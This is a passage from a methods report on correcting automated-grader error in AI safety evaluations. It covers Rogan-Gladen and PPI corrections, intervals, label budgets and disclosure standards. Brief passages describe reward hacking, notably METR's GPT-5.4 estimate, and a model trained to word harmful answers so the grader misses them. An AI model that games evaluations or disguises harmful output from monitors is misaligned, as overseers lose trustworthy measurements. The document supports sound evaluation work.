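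For scores from 1 to 10, the researchers assume an underlying continuous scale with cut-off points between the scores. In their worked examples, an imaginary researcher grades 100 answers and then gives them to an automatic grader. The statistical model correctly detects that the grader is harsher than she is. Later examples add two chatbots, several graders, differences between questions and a preference for long answers. All the data are simulated, so the examples show what the method can detect but not how biased real graders are.

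Dubois and colleagues mention a convention that treats a coefficient between −0.18 and 0.18 as too small to matter. That range may be too wide for rare behaviour, because with their coding a β₁ of 0.18 would raise a human rate of 2.0% to a reported rate of 2.8%.

At least in its simplest form, with only β₀ and β₁, the framework is better suited to finding biases than to correcting a rate. The 500 labelled responses imply that the grader's odds of flagging are 3.2 times the human odds. Dividing the test set's odds by 3.2 gives a reasonable corrected rate of 2.2%. But if the model were perfectly safe, the reported rate would be 5%, and the same division would give 1.6% instead of zero. False positives set a minimum reported rate, and dividing the odds by a constant can't bring it to zero. β₁ would also be zero for any grader whose misses and false flags balanced, even if it made many mistakes.

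An evaluator can avoid both problems by fitting a model that predicts the grader's label from the human label, style and the other features. The model gives a sensitivity and specificity for each kind of response, which the evaluator can put into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

### Correcting a comparison between two models

When a developer releases a new model, it is tempting to reuse the calibration set from the old one. Fiedler examines what happens if the grader's error rates differ between the two. With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen comparison reduces to

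corrected difference = reported difference / J.

As long as J is positive and below 1, the correction enlarges the reported difference but can't change its sign. If the raw rates put the models in the wrong order, the correction makes that order look more convincing.

This happens in the earlier example of models A and B, whose true rates were 4% and 2% but whose reported rates were 5.5% and 7.7%. Correcting both with the grader's error rates on A's outputs gives 4.0% for A and 6.5% for B, whereas correcting B with the grader's error rates on B's own outputs gives 2.0%.

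Fiedler tested the methods on four MMLU-Pro subjects, using a random third of the questions in each for calibration. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader. The shared correction uses Qwen's calibration data for both models, and the last two columns use separate data for each model, which takes twice as many human labels.

| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
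|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |

The shared correction is further from the true difference than the uncorrected difference is in every subject. In biology it turns a 4.8-point lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections remove the systematic bias, but their results vary too much to be useful with graders this inaccurate. PPI++ is closest in maths and engineering. In law, only the uncorrected difference is closer, and that is by chance.

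The PPI++ result in biology is far too high, probably more because the random third of questions used for calibration happened to favour Gemma than because of the grader. Fiedler's published error rates imply that Gemma got 193 of those 239 questions right and Qwen got 163, a lead of 12.6 points. Because the grader was so weak, PPI++ relied mostly on the human-style labels. Using the answer key on those 239 questions and ignoring the grader would have given almost the same wrong result.

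PPI++ still needs a second calibration set to correct a second model's rate. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses one model's calibration data to correct another's rate, the estimate is unbiased only when λ = 1/J. That choice of λ turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, before trusting a shared correction. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear reason not to trust a shared correction. In simulations with J at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, a shared correction gave a more biased result than no correction.

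As Fiedler warns, a small ΔJ doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe. In maths, the shared correction did badly even though the difference in J could have been due to chance. ΔJ can even be almost zero when the error rates are very different. For example, the image-prompt filter NSFW-T had the same J for standard and African American English but flagged far more prompts in the latter. If the true rate were 5%, the filter would report 35% for African American English, and correcting that figure with its error rates for standard English would still give 35%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the problem and takes no more human labels than calculating ΔJ.

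## How uncertain the corrected rate is and how many labels it takes

A correction can be right on average and still be too imprecise to use. In biology, Fiedler's separate Rogan-Gladen corrections gave a difference between Gemma and Qwen of −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −64 to +53. The interval is wide because the grader was weak and its error rates were estimated from a limited number of human labels.

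### Three sources of uncertainty

The Rogan-Gladen estimate combines the reported rate, the specificity and the sensitivity, and chance affects all three. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²,

where

- A = reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / n
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀
- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁

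Here n is the number of responses in the test set, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses in the calibration set. A is the sampling error of the test set. B and C come from measuring the grader's error rates on a finite number of human labels. The formula is an approximation that assumes the error in each input is small.

In the running example, the grader flags 67 of 1,000 responses, and the corrected rate is 2.0%. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from each source, in percentage points. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors.

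| Source | 100 safe and 100 unsafe labels | 2,000 safe and 100 unsafe labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | 2.51 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Combined | 2.68 | 1.09 |
| 95% interval for the true rate | 0 to 7.3% | 0 to 4.1% |

These are normal-approximation intervals, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with negative values cut off at zero. The uncorrected interval of 5.2% to 8.2% is much narrower than the first one, but it excludes the true rate.

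Grading more responses helps little when the specificity is poorly known. With 100 safe labels, the interval still reaches 7.0% after enlarging the test set to 10,000 responses. With 2,000 safe labels, the same enlargement narrows the interval to 0.7% to 3.3%, because the smaller test set had been the largest source of error.

### When a simple interval is too narrow

The simple interval fails badly if the grader makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. If the calibration set has 100 safe responses, the grader has a 37% chance of flagging none of them. The measured specificity is then 100%, and term B is zero, as if the evaluator knew the specificity exactly. With 109 flags in 10,000 responses and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is 1.2%, more than ten times the true rate, and the interval runs from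 1.0% to 1.5%.

Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval that prevents this. It adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary mistake to each group of calibration responses, safe and unsafe, and about two imaginary flags and two imaginary passes to the test set. It also shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In the example with no observed false alarms, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to 2.2%, which is wide but contains the true rate. For the grader in the running example, it runs from 0 to 6.5% with 100 safe labels and from 0 to 4.3% with 2,000.

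They tested the adjusted interval in simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, using the earlier grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. They tried 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions of each. The adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy, while the uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies. Other combinations of error rates gave similar results. But the simulated graders all had error rates of at least 10%, and the lowest true accuracy above zero was 5%, so the results are weaker evidence about a highly specific grader of rare behaviour.

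*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It warns that at rates near one in a thousand, uncertainty about specificity outweighs all other sources of uncertainty, and the corrected interval contains the true rate less often than it should.

An evaluator can also obtain an interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that decides whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program draws 82 papers at random from the original 82, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the reported rate. It then draws a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that chance would allow and uses them to correct the rate. The interval is the middle 95% of the corrected rates. The program draws whole papers instead of single pairs because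 pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. A safety evaluator who sends each prompt ten times should draw whole prompts for the same reason.

All these methods measure only chance error. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the correction that reused Qwen's calibration data for Gemma had a 95% interval from −49 to −19 points, although the true difference was +4.8. More labels of the same kind would have narrowed that interval around the wrong value.

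### Dividing the labels between safe and unsafe responses

When the behaviour is rare, specificity matters much more than sensitivity because nearly every response is one the grader could wrongly flag. At a true rate of 2%, the variance formula multiplies the variance of the specificity estimate by 0.96 and that of the sensitivity estimate by 0.0004. In the running example, overestimating the specificity by two points raises the corrected rate from 2.0% to 4.3%, and underestimating it by two points lowers the rate to −0.4%. A ten-point error in the sensitivity moves the corrected rate only to 1.8% or 2.3%.

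Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

safe labels / unsafe labels ≈ (1 / reported rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, such as ten responses of each kind, to get rough error rates. In the running example, the rule gives about ten safe labels for each unsafe one, so 200 labels would be 182 safe and 18 unsafe. This split gives a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 for an even split.

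The rule assumes an accurate grader, whose reported rate is close to the true rate. For rare behaviour the two rates can differ greatly. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 36 safe labels for each unsafe one, but that would lower the standard error only slightly further and leave five or six unsafe responses for measuring the sensitivity. The rule's 18 unsafe responses are therefore the better choice.

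A person has to read a response to know whether it is safe, so an evaluator can't pick out 182 safe responses and 18 unsafe ones in advance. But the evaluator needs mostly safe responses, and those are the easiest to find. In the running example, about 1,960 of 2,000 randomly chosen responses would be safe.

At moderate rates, both error rates matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimates how many skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, have security vulnerabilities. The classifier's reported rate was 26.1%. In a human-checked sample, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and passed 129 of 137 harmless ones, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%. The small correction does not mean the estimate is precise, because by the variance formula the calibration labels alone leave an uncertainty of about five points either way. More than two fifths of the variance from those labels comes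 from the sensitivity.

The number of labels needed depends more on the quality of the grader than on how the labels are divided. The next table assumes a true rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 90% and a test set large enough that its sampling error is negligible. It leaves out the small number of unsafe labels needed to measure sensitivity.

| Method | Labels for an interval of ±1 point | Labels for ±0.5 points |
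|---|---|---|
| Grader with 90% specificity | 5,200 safe | 20,800 safe |
| Grader with 95% specificity | 2,400 safe | 9,700 safe |
| Grader with 99% specificity | 460 safe | 1,800 safe |
| Human labels alone | 750 random | 3,000 random |

Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% cuts the number of labels by about four fifths.

### When the grader helps at all

The last row of that table shows that an evaluator could ignore the grader from the running example, label 750 random responses, and get the same precision as a Rogan-Gladen correction with 2,400 safe labels.

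Other corrections use the labels more efficiently. Chen and colleagues give the variance of prediction-powered inference (PPI) as

reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / n + [share of wrong labels − (average error)²] / m,

where m is the number of randomly chosen calibration responses. For human labels alone, the variance is true rate × (1 − true rate) / m. PPI++ multiplies this human-only variance by

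1 − ρ² × n / (n + m),

if its weight λ has the best possible value. Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. This factor is never above 1, so in large samples a well-tuned PPI++ can't be less precise than the human labels it uses.

With 200 random human labels and another 1,000 responses that only the grader has labelled, the running grader gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

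| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| PPI | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 0.9 | 2.2 |

At a true rate of 50%, every correction is more precise than human labels alone. At 2%, Rogan-Gladen and PPI are much less precise than human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms vary more from sample to sample than the rare unsafe responses do. PPI++ still helps at 2%, but only as much as 47 extra human labels would, compared with about 305 at 50% with the same grader.

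The figures for 2% are rough because 200 random responses contain only four unsafe ones on average. About 2% of such samples contain none and so provide no estimate of sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of random human labels, assuming an unlimited test set. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the corrected estimate is more precise only when the true rate is far enough from 0% and 100%. When both are 90%, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. When both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%, and at 99% it is 1% to 99%. The condition changes when sensitivity and specificity differ. For example, with a true rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the specificity must be above about 98.6%.

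They tested seven current models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. None met this condition in comparisons of the model Alpaca-13B with its opponents, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with human preferences. Preferences are often a matter of taste, so a safety grader might be more accurate, but the low rates in safety evaluations also make the condition stricter.

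An imprecise correction can be worse than none. In another test, Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their share of wins on Chatbot Arena, repeating this with 100 random calibration sets. The uncorrected labels from GPT-4.1 gave the right order 86% of the time. Correcting them with a calibration set of 10% of the data lowered this to 46%. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the corrected labels gave the right order 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the uncorrected ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the uncorrected labels never gave the right order, but correcting them with 10% of the data raised the figure to 37%.

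### Precision and robustness

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI estimates vary less than Rogan-Gladen estimates in large random samples, and they ran simulations to measure the difference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals.

The same order appeared in real data from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 graded contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Calibration used 10% of each dataset, or 41 to 49 human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, as expected of intervals that cover most of the possible range. A simple interval from the human labels alone would have been 23 to 26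 points wide, so even PPI++ showed no visible gain from using these weak graders.

This order can change when the calibration set is not a random sample of the responses being evaluated. Suppose the labels in the running example come from an older model with a true rate of 4%, while the new model's true rate is 2% and the grader's error rates are the same on both. With 200 labels, PPI++ gives 3.4% on average. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in percentage points), which combines this kind of bias with chance error, again with 1,000 graded test responses.

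| Method | 200 labels from the older model | 2,000 labels from the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| PPI | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With 200 labels, Rogan-Gladen is unbiased but has so much chance error that it is the least accurate method. With 2,000 labels, its chance error is smaller, while PPI++ is still biased. Plain PPI does poorly on the half-unsafe set but well here, because the grader's average error hardly changes between true rates of 2% and 4%.

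### False findings from uncorrected scores

Evaluators often use a significance test to decide whether two models differ. At the usual 5% level, a sound test wrongly reports a difference between equal models 5% of the time. If the grader's error rates differ between the models, a test on the grader's raw labels can wrongly report a difference far more often.

For example, two models both give unsafe responses 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of each model's unsafe responses. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe responses and 7% of the second's. With 1,000 responses from each model, the test finds a significant difference about 29% of the time. With 10,000, it finds one 99% of the time, because the larger sample makes the grader's bias easier to detect.

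Arawjo simulated this problem in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) while developing evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement between the grader and humans reduced the risk of a false finding but did not remove it. Even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers commonly call "almost perfect", tests on uncorrected labels showed a difference that did not exist about 37% of the time.

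On five-point ratings, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures. This is probably because random mistakes hide a grader's bias when agreement is low, and the test can detect that bias when the grader is more consistent.

The 37% depends on the biases that Arawjo programmed into the simulated graders, so it isn't an estimate of how often published comparisons are wrong. When the simulated grader had no bias, the rate of false findings stayed near 5%. The rate also stayed near 5% for PPI-corrected versions of nine common tests, in more than 2,000 simulated situations per test, provided that people labelled a random sample.

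Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays, written on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models then scored the essays, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The models' scores nevertheless differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), largely because the models overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. After a PPI correction using the human scores for those 120 essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When the correction was repeated 300 times with different random samples of human scores, the test found a significant difference 5% of the time.

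A corrected comparison can also be too uncertain to support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's results differed by 11.3 points between two experimental conditions. Correction with 48 calibration items per condition reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which includes zero. The main human rater's labels gave a difference of 7.0 points, so the correction moved the estimate in the right direction but too far.

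To judge whether a grader is worth using, Arawjo recommends calculating an effective number of human labels,

m / [1 − ρ² × n / (n + m)],

which is the number that would give the same precision without the grader. The recommended minimum for ρ² is 0.4, where the grader makes the human labels worth roughly one and a half times as many. Below 0.2, it adds almost nothing. The grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.23 at a true rate of 2%, close to that lower limit, even though it labels 94.9% of responses correctly. At a true rate of 50%, its ρ² is 0.72.

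Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition, and evalstats does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15. Those minimums suit essay scores and other outcomes that vary from item to item. They are far too low for an unsafe behaviour with a true rate of 2%, because a random sample of 30 responses has a 55% chance of containing no examples of it.

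## What an evaluation report should disclose

To correct a published rate, a reader needs to know how many responses the grader labelled correctly and incorrectly in a human-labelled sample. Most guidance on evaluation reports asks evaluators only to name the grader, say whether anyone compared it with people, and put an interval around the result. Evaluators could do all of that for the running example without revealing that nearly three quarters of the flags are false.

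### What existing guidance asks for

The most detailed list is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing, and three of them concern automated graders. A developer has to name the model that did the grading, describe its instructions, and state whether anyone validated the grader against human graders "or another auto-grader". To earn the full point for validation, the developer must report a summary statistic of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa or a rank correlation, or briefly explain why it skipped validation.

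Agreement with another automated grader is weak evidence, since graders often make the same mistakes. Agreement with people is better evidence, but it doesn't show which way the grader errs. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, three microbiologists regrade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. Rank correlation measures only whether two sets of scores put the responses in the same order, so a grader that gave every response two points too many would still have a correlation of 1. For scores like these, a reader needs the average difference between the grader's scores and the experts', which prediction-powered inference subtracts, and for yes-or-no labels, the two error rates. STREAM doesn't require reports to include these figures.

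Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives broader advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by government bodies that test AI. It tells evaluators to share the prompt and version of any language model they use as a grader, and to say how far people audited it. It also warns that a grader counting refusals may make systematic mistakes that skew the result "in one direction or another", but it doesn't ask evaluators to publish the size of the skew.

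ISED calls for a confidence interval in almost every report. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. That interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for grading errors. Suppose a language model graded the answers and accepted every right answer and half of the wrong ones. Then only 66 of the 83 accepted answers would actually be right, and a score of 66% is well below the interval.

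The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach to uncertainty in NIST AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft names two sources of statistical variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items. Grader error is not one of them. NIST has also tested a more precise way to calculate uncertainty on 22 models and three benchmarks, but those benchmarks have answer keys, which leave little for a grader to judge.

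*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the advice closest to the methods in the last two sections. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. In July 2026, its document still linked to the NIST draft. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to validate a grader "against human judgements on a representative sample", check it for bias, and consider prediction-powered inference. An evaluator who did all this would have the numbers needed to calculate a corrected rate.

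The Network asks evaluators to keep the grader's logs, but it doesn't ask them to publish the grader's error rates. The document also excludes tests of safeguards, refusals, and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover jailbreak success rates, over-refusal, sycophancy or deception. In these evaluations, the property being measured is often rare and grader error matters most. Evaluators can still apply the document's advice to them.

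The Network also recommends using the same graders and rubrics for every model, so that evaluators compare "the outputs themselves rather than differences in how they are judged". Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed that using the same grader doesn't ensure this.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about ways a score can mislead other than grader error. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and their checks on validity, but it does not list grader error rates. The validity checks include one for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

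One of OpenAI's examples nevertheless corrects for false positives. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the apparent successes were reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI says readers should be able to see which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. The same reasoning supports publishing both a raw and a corrected rate for unsafe responses. Reviewing only the successes, like multiplying by precision, misses any successes that the scorer marked as failures.

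None of these four, STREAM, ISED, the Network and OpenAI, asks for a grader's false-positive and false-negative rates.

### What evaluators publish now

Evidence suggests that evaluators often leave out more basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published results and checks how well each is documented. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outside parties' entries contained 16.6%.

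The tool takes these settings from a shared database, so it may count a setting as missing when the developer published it elsewhere. The settings, such as the temperature and the prompt template, concern how the tested model wrote its answers, so a result could have all of them and still come with no information about the grader. Reuel and colleagues' wider framework includes a group of items called "scoring & validation", but none of the four signals the tool displays measures grader error.

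They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different graders, prompts or settings could account for some of the differences, but with so little documentation, readers usually can't tell which.

Publications vary widely in what they disclose about a grader. Anthropic described its grading for Claude Fable 5.1 as "deliberately conservative", which suggests that the reported rate of harmful responses is too high, but a reader can't tell from the phrase by how much. OpenAI published no error rates with its 2025 estimates of mental-health emergencies among ChatGPT users.

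FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard comes much closer to full disclosure. It names the grading model, describes the three grading prompts, and gives the counts of false flags and misses for each subject and for several of the models.

MLCommons published both of the grader's error rates for its jailbreak benchmark, and they were incompatible with the benchmark's own results. Outsiders could find this problem only because MLCommons had published the rates. If it had reported only a kappa, the results would have looked sounder but been just as doubtful. A developer that discloses nothing about its grader may have the same problem.

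### Nine things to disclose

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a graded rate, and the mistake that each item prevents.

| What to disclose | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The grader's name, version, settings and prompt | Taking a change of grader for a change in the model |
| The definition of a positive, including how it treats partial help and fiction | Comparing two rates that count different things |
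| Counts of correct flags, false flags, misses and correct passes | Trusting a high accuracy or kappa that depends on the mix of responses |
| How the evaluator chose the calibration set | Applying error rates from responses that were easier or harder to grade |
| How often the human labellers agreed, as counts | Blaming the grader for doubtful human labels |
| Error rates for each model and each kind of text | Reporting a difference between models that comes from the grader |
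| The raw rate and the corrected rate | Hiding how much the result depends on the correction |
| An interval that covers grader error | Being confident in a wrong number |
| The counting rule for repeated responses | Taking an accumulation of false flags for a successful attack |

The guidance covers some of these well. McCaslin et al. and ISED both ask for the grader's version and instructions. The Network asks evaluators to document how they combine repeated attempts at the same item, because counting an item as a success if any attempt succeeds measures something different from averaging over the attempts.

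A report should give the counts as well as the percentages. The leaderboard's false-positive rate in biology was 0%, measured on 20 safe responses. A grader that wrongly flags 14% of safe responses would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 20. If there had been no false positives in 2,000 safe responses, a reader could rule out any rate much above 0.15%.

The grader's version matters because a newer grader can change the reported rate even if the model stays the same. In the running example, raising the specificity from 95% to 97% would lower the reported rate from 6.7% to 4.7%. A developer that changed graders between two models could mistake the drop for progress. Running the new grader on the old model's responses too would prevent this mistake. METR did something similar when it moved its tests to new software. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and evaluated models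 again under the new setup.

Readers also need the grader's name to tell whether it comes from the same model family as the tested model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own family and scored them more favourably.

The calibration set shouldn't include responses that the evaluator used to write or improve the grader's prompt. A prompt adjusted until it handles 50 difficult responses correctly will look better on those 50 than on new ones. For tests of a model's abilities, the Network similarly recommends keeping the items used for tuning completely separate from those used for the final result, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

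If the content is harmless, the evaluator can also publish the label of every response. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST's draft already suggests that evaluators consider item-level results and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. With the labels and transcripts, outsiders could relabel a sample themselves and look for grading errors. Such errors affected the Princeton researchers' measurements of how well AI agents predict their own success on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. Almost every agent's predictions looked better when the researchers left out tasks with known grading errors, because an agent that is rightly confident that it solved a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

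### A specimen statement

For the running example, an evaluator could write the following. The figures on agreement and informal text are invented to fit the example.

> The grader flagged 67 of 1,000 responses (6.7%; 95% interval 5.2% to 8.2%, sampling error only). After correcting for the grader's mistakes, the evaluators estimate that 2.0% of responses were unsafe (95% interval 0 to 4.1%, covering sampling error and the uncertainty in the grader's measured error rates). A response is unsafe if it gives specific, usable help with the harmful request, even if it opens with a refusal or presents the help as fiction. The model answered each of 1,000 prompts once, and the grader labelled each answer once. The grader was Model G, version of 4 May 2026, at temperature 0, and Appendix B contains its prompt. The calibration set consists of 2,100 responses from the previous model to the same kinds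 of prompt. The grader flagged 90 of 100 unsafe responses in this set (sensitivity 90%) and passed 1,900 of 2,000 safe ones (specificity 95%). The evaluators added unsafe responses to the set without looking at the grader's labels, and used none of the set to write the grader's prompt. Two people labelled every calibration response without seeing the grader's label or each other's. Both marked 88 responses unsafe and both marked 1,980 safe. A third person settled the remaining 32 and judged 12 of them unsafe. The grader wrongly flagged 48 of 1,600 safe formal responses (3%) and 52 of 400 safe informal ones (13%). Of the new model's 1,000 responses, 20% were informal. The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model as on the previous one, which the evaluators have not tested.

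A reader can calculate a kappa of 0.84 from the agreement counts and see that the two labellers agreed on 88 of the 120 responses that either of them marked unsafe. The reader can also use the figures for informal text to adjust the false-positive rate if a later model writes more casually. With 60% informal responses, the rate would be 9% instead of 5%.

The last paragraph of the statement is the most important one. Suppose that the developer's policy is to release a model only if fewer than 5% of its responses are unsafe. The raw rate of 6.7% is over the limit, while the whole corrected interval is under it. The decision to release therefore depends on a specificity that the evaluators measured on a different model. If the specificity on the new model is something else, the same 67 flags imply a different rate:

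| Specificity on the new model | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 6.4% |

A specificity of 99% is plausible. If the previous model wrote long, cautious answers and the new model refuses in a single line, the new model's safe responses will be much easier to grade. At that specificity, the new model's true rate would be 6.4%, which is outside the corrected interval because the interval covers only chance errors in the measured rates.

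A report should publish both the raw and corrected rates, with a table like the one above, even though the correction is fragile. The raw rate also depends on an assumption, that the grader makes no mistakes or that its mistakes cancel out, and here the calibration set gives strong evidence against it. Publishing only the raw rate would hide that evidence. But the correction also gives a developer a respectable way to turn a bad number into a good one, so the developer should decide before the test which rate the release decision will use. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that, for capability tests, developers state whether they set their thresholds before or after seeing the results.

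### The cost of labels

One practical objection is that human labels are expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, says the cost and slowness of expert grading limit how many evaluations anyone can run. A standard that adds much work may also go unused. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid requirements that go far beyond what a rigorous evaluation already involves, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have historically not adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

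However, most of the nine items take almost no effort to report, because an evaluator already knows which grader they used, what its prompt was and how they counted repeated responses. The human labels are expensive, but an evaluator may need fewer of them than the specimen suggests.

The evaluator in the running example could have people read all 67 flagged responses and a random 200 of the 933 that the grader passed. On average, the readers would find 18 unsafe responses among the 67. They would most likely find none among the 200, and in that case, with 95% confidence, at most about 12 of the 933 are unsafe. The total would then be between 18 and 30 unsafe responses out of 1,000, or 1.8% to 3.0%.

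Once sampling error is included, this method has a margin of about one percentage point either way, compared with about two for the correction in the specimen. It needs 267 labels instead of 2,100. It also avoids the specimen's doubtful assumption, because every label is for one of the new model's responses. At a minute per response and $27.50 an hour, paying one person to label them all would cost about $120. Difficult material takes longer. The graders in one of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers spend an average of eight minutes per question, and at that speed 267 responses would take about 36 hours.

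If the larger calibration set already exists, a developer that tests dozens of versions can still apply it to each one without further labeling. The evaluator can then use the 267 new labels to check whether the old error rates still hold. If they do, about 49 of the 67 flags should turn out to be false. If only ten are false, the old specificity no longer applies and the evaluator shouldn't use it for the correction.

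The saving is greatest when the grader flags few responses. If it had flagged 400 of the 1,000, reading every flagged response would take six times as much work, and it would be more sensible to read a random sample of them. An evaluator who can't obtain any labels can still publish the raw rate, state that nobody has checked the grader, and show what the true rate would be under several plausible error rates.

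### What to keep private

A drawback of publishing a grader's exact prompt is that a developer can train a model to satisfy it without making unsafe responses any rarer. Suppose a developer trains the running example's model to avoid the long warnings that trigger false flags, and the grader's specificity rises from 95% to 99%. The reported rate falls by more than half, from 6.7% to 2.8%, while the true rate is still 2.0%. Training could also teach a model to word harmful answers in ways that the grader misses, which is worse because it lowers the reported rate by hiding the responses the test is supposed to count.

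Evaluators already withhold test questions for a similar reason. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI says that models overfit to widely distributed tests. Scale AI kept the data for its new chemistry benchmark private. It developed the benchmark with CAISSI (until recently CAISI), the NIST centre that drafted AI 800-2.

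An outside evaluator can likewise publish the definition of a positive, the grader's version and the error counts, and give the full prompt only to a trusted third party. The MLCommons benchmark shows that an evaluator can publish error rates without the grader's configuration. Withholding the prompt makes the result harder to reproduce, but publishing an example or a shortened prompt partly offsets this.

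Secrecy doesn't help when the developer runs the evaluation itself, because it already has the prompt, so the protection has to come from fresh labels. If people label a random sample of the tuned model's responses, they will find the specificity is now 99%, and the corrected rate will still be 2.0%. If they label enough of the responses the grader passed, they will also find harmful answers that the model has learned to disguise. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, and a reader should be warier of an unchecked grader when the evaluator and the developer are the same company.

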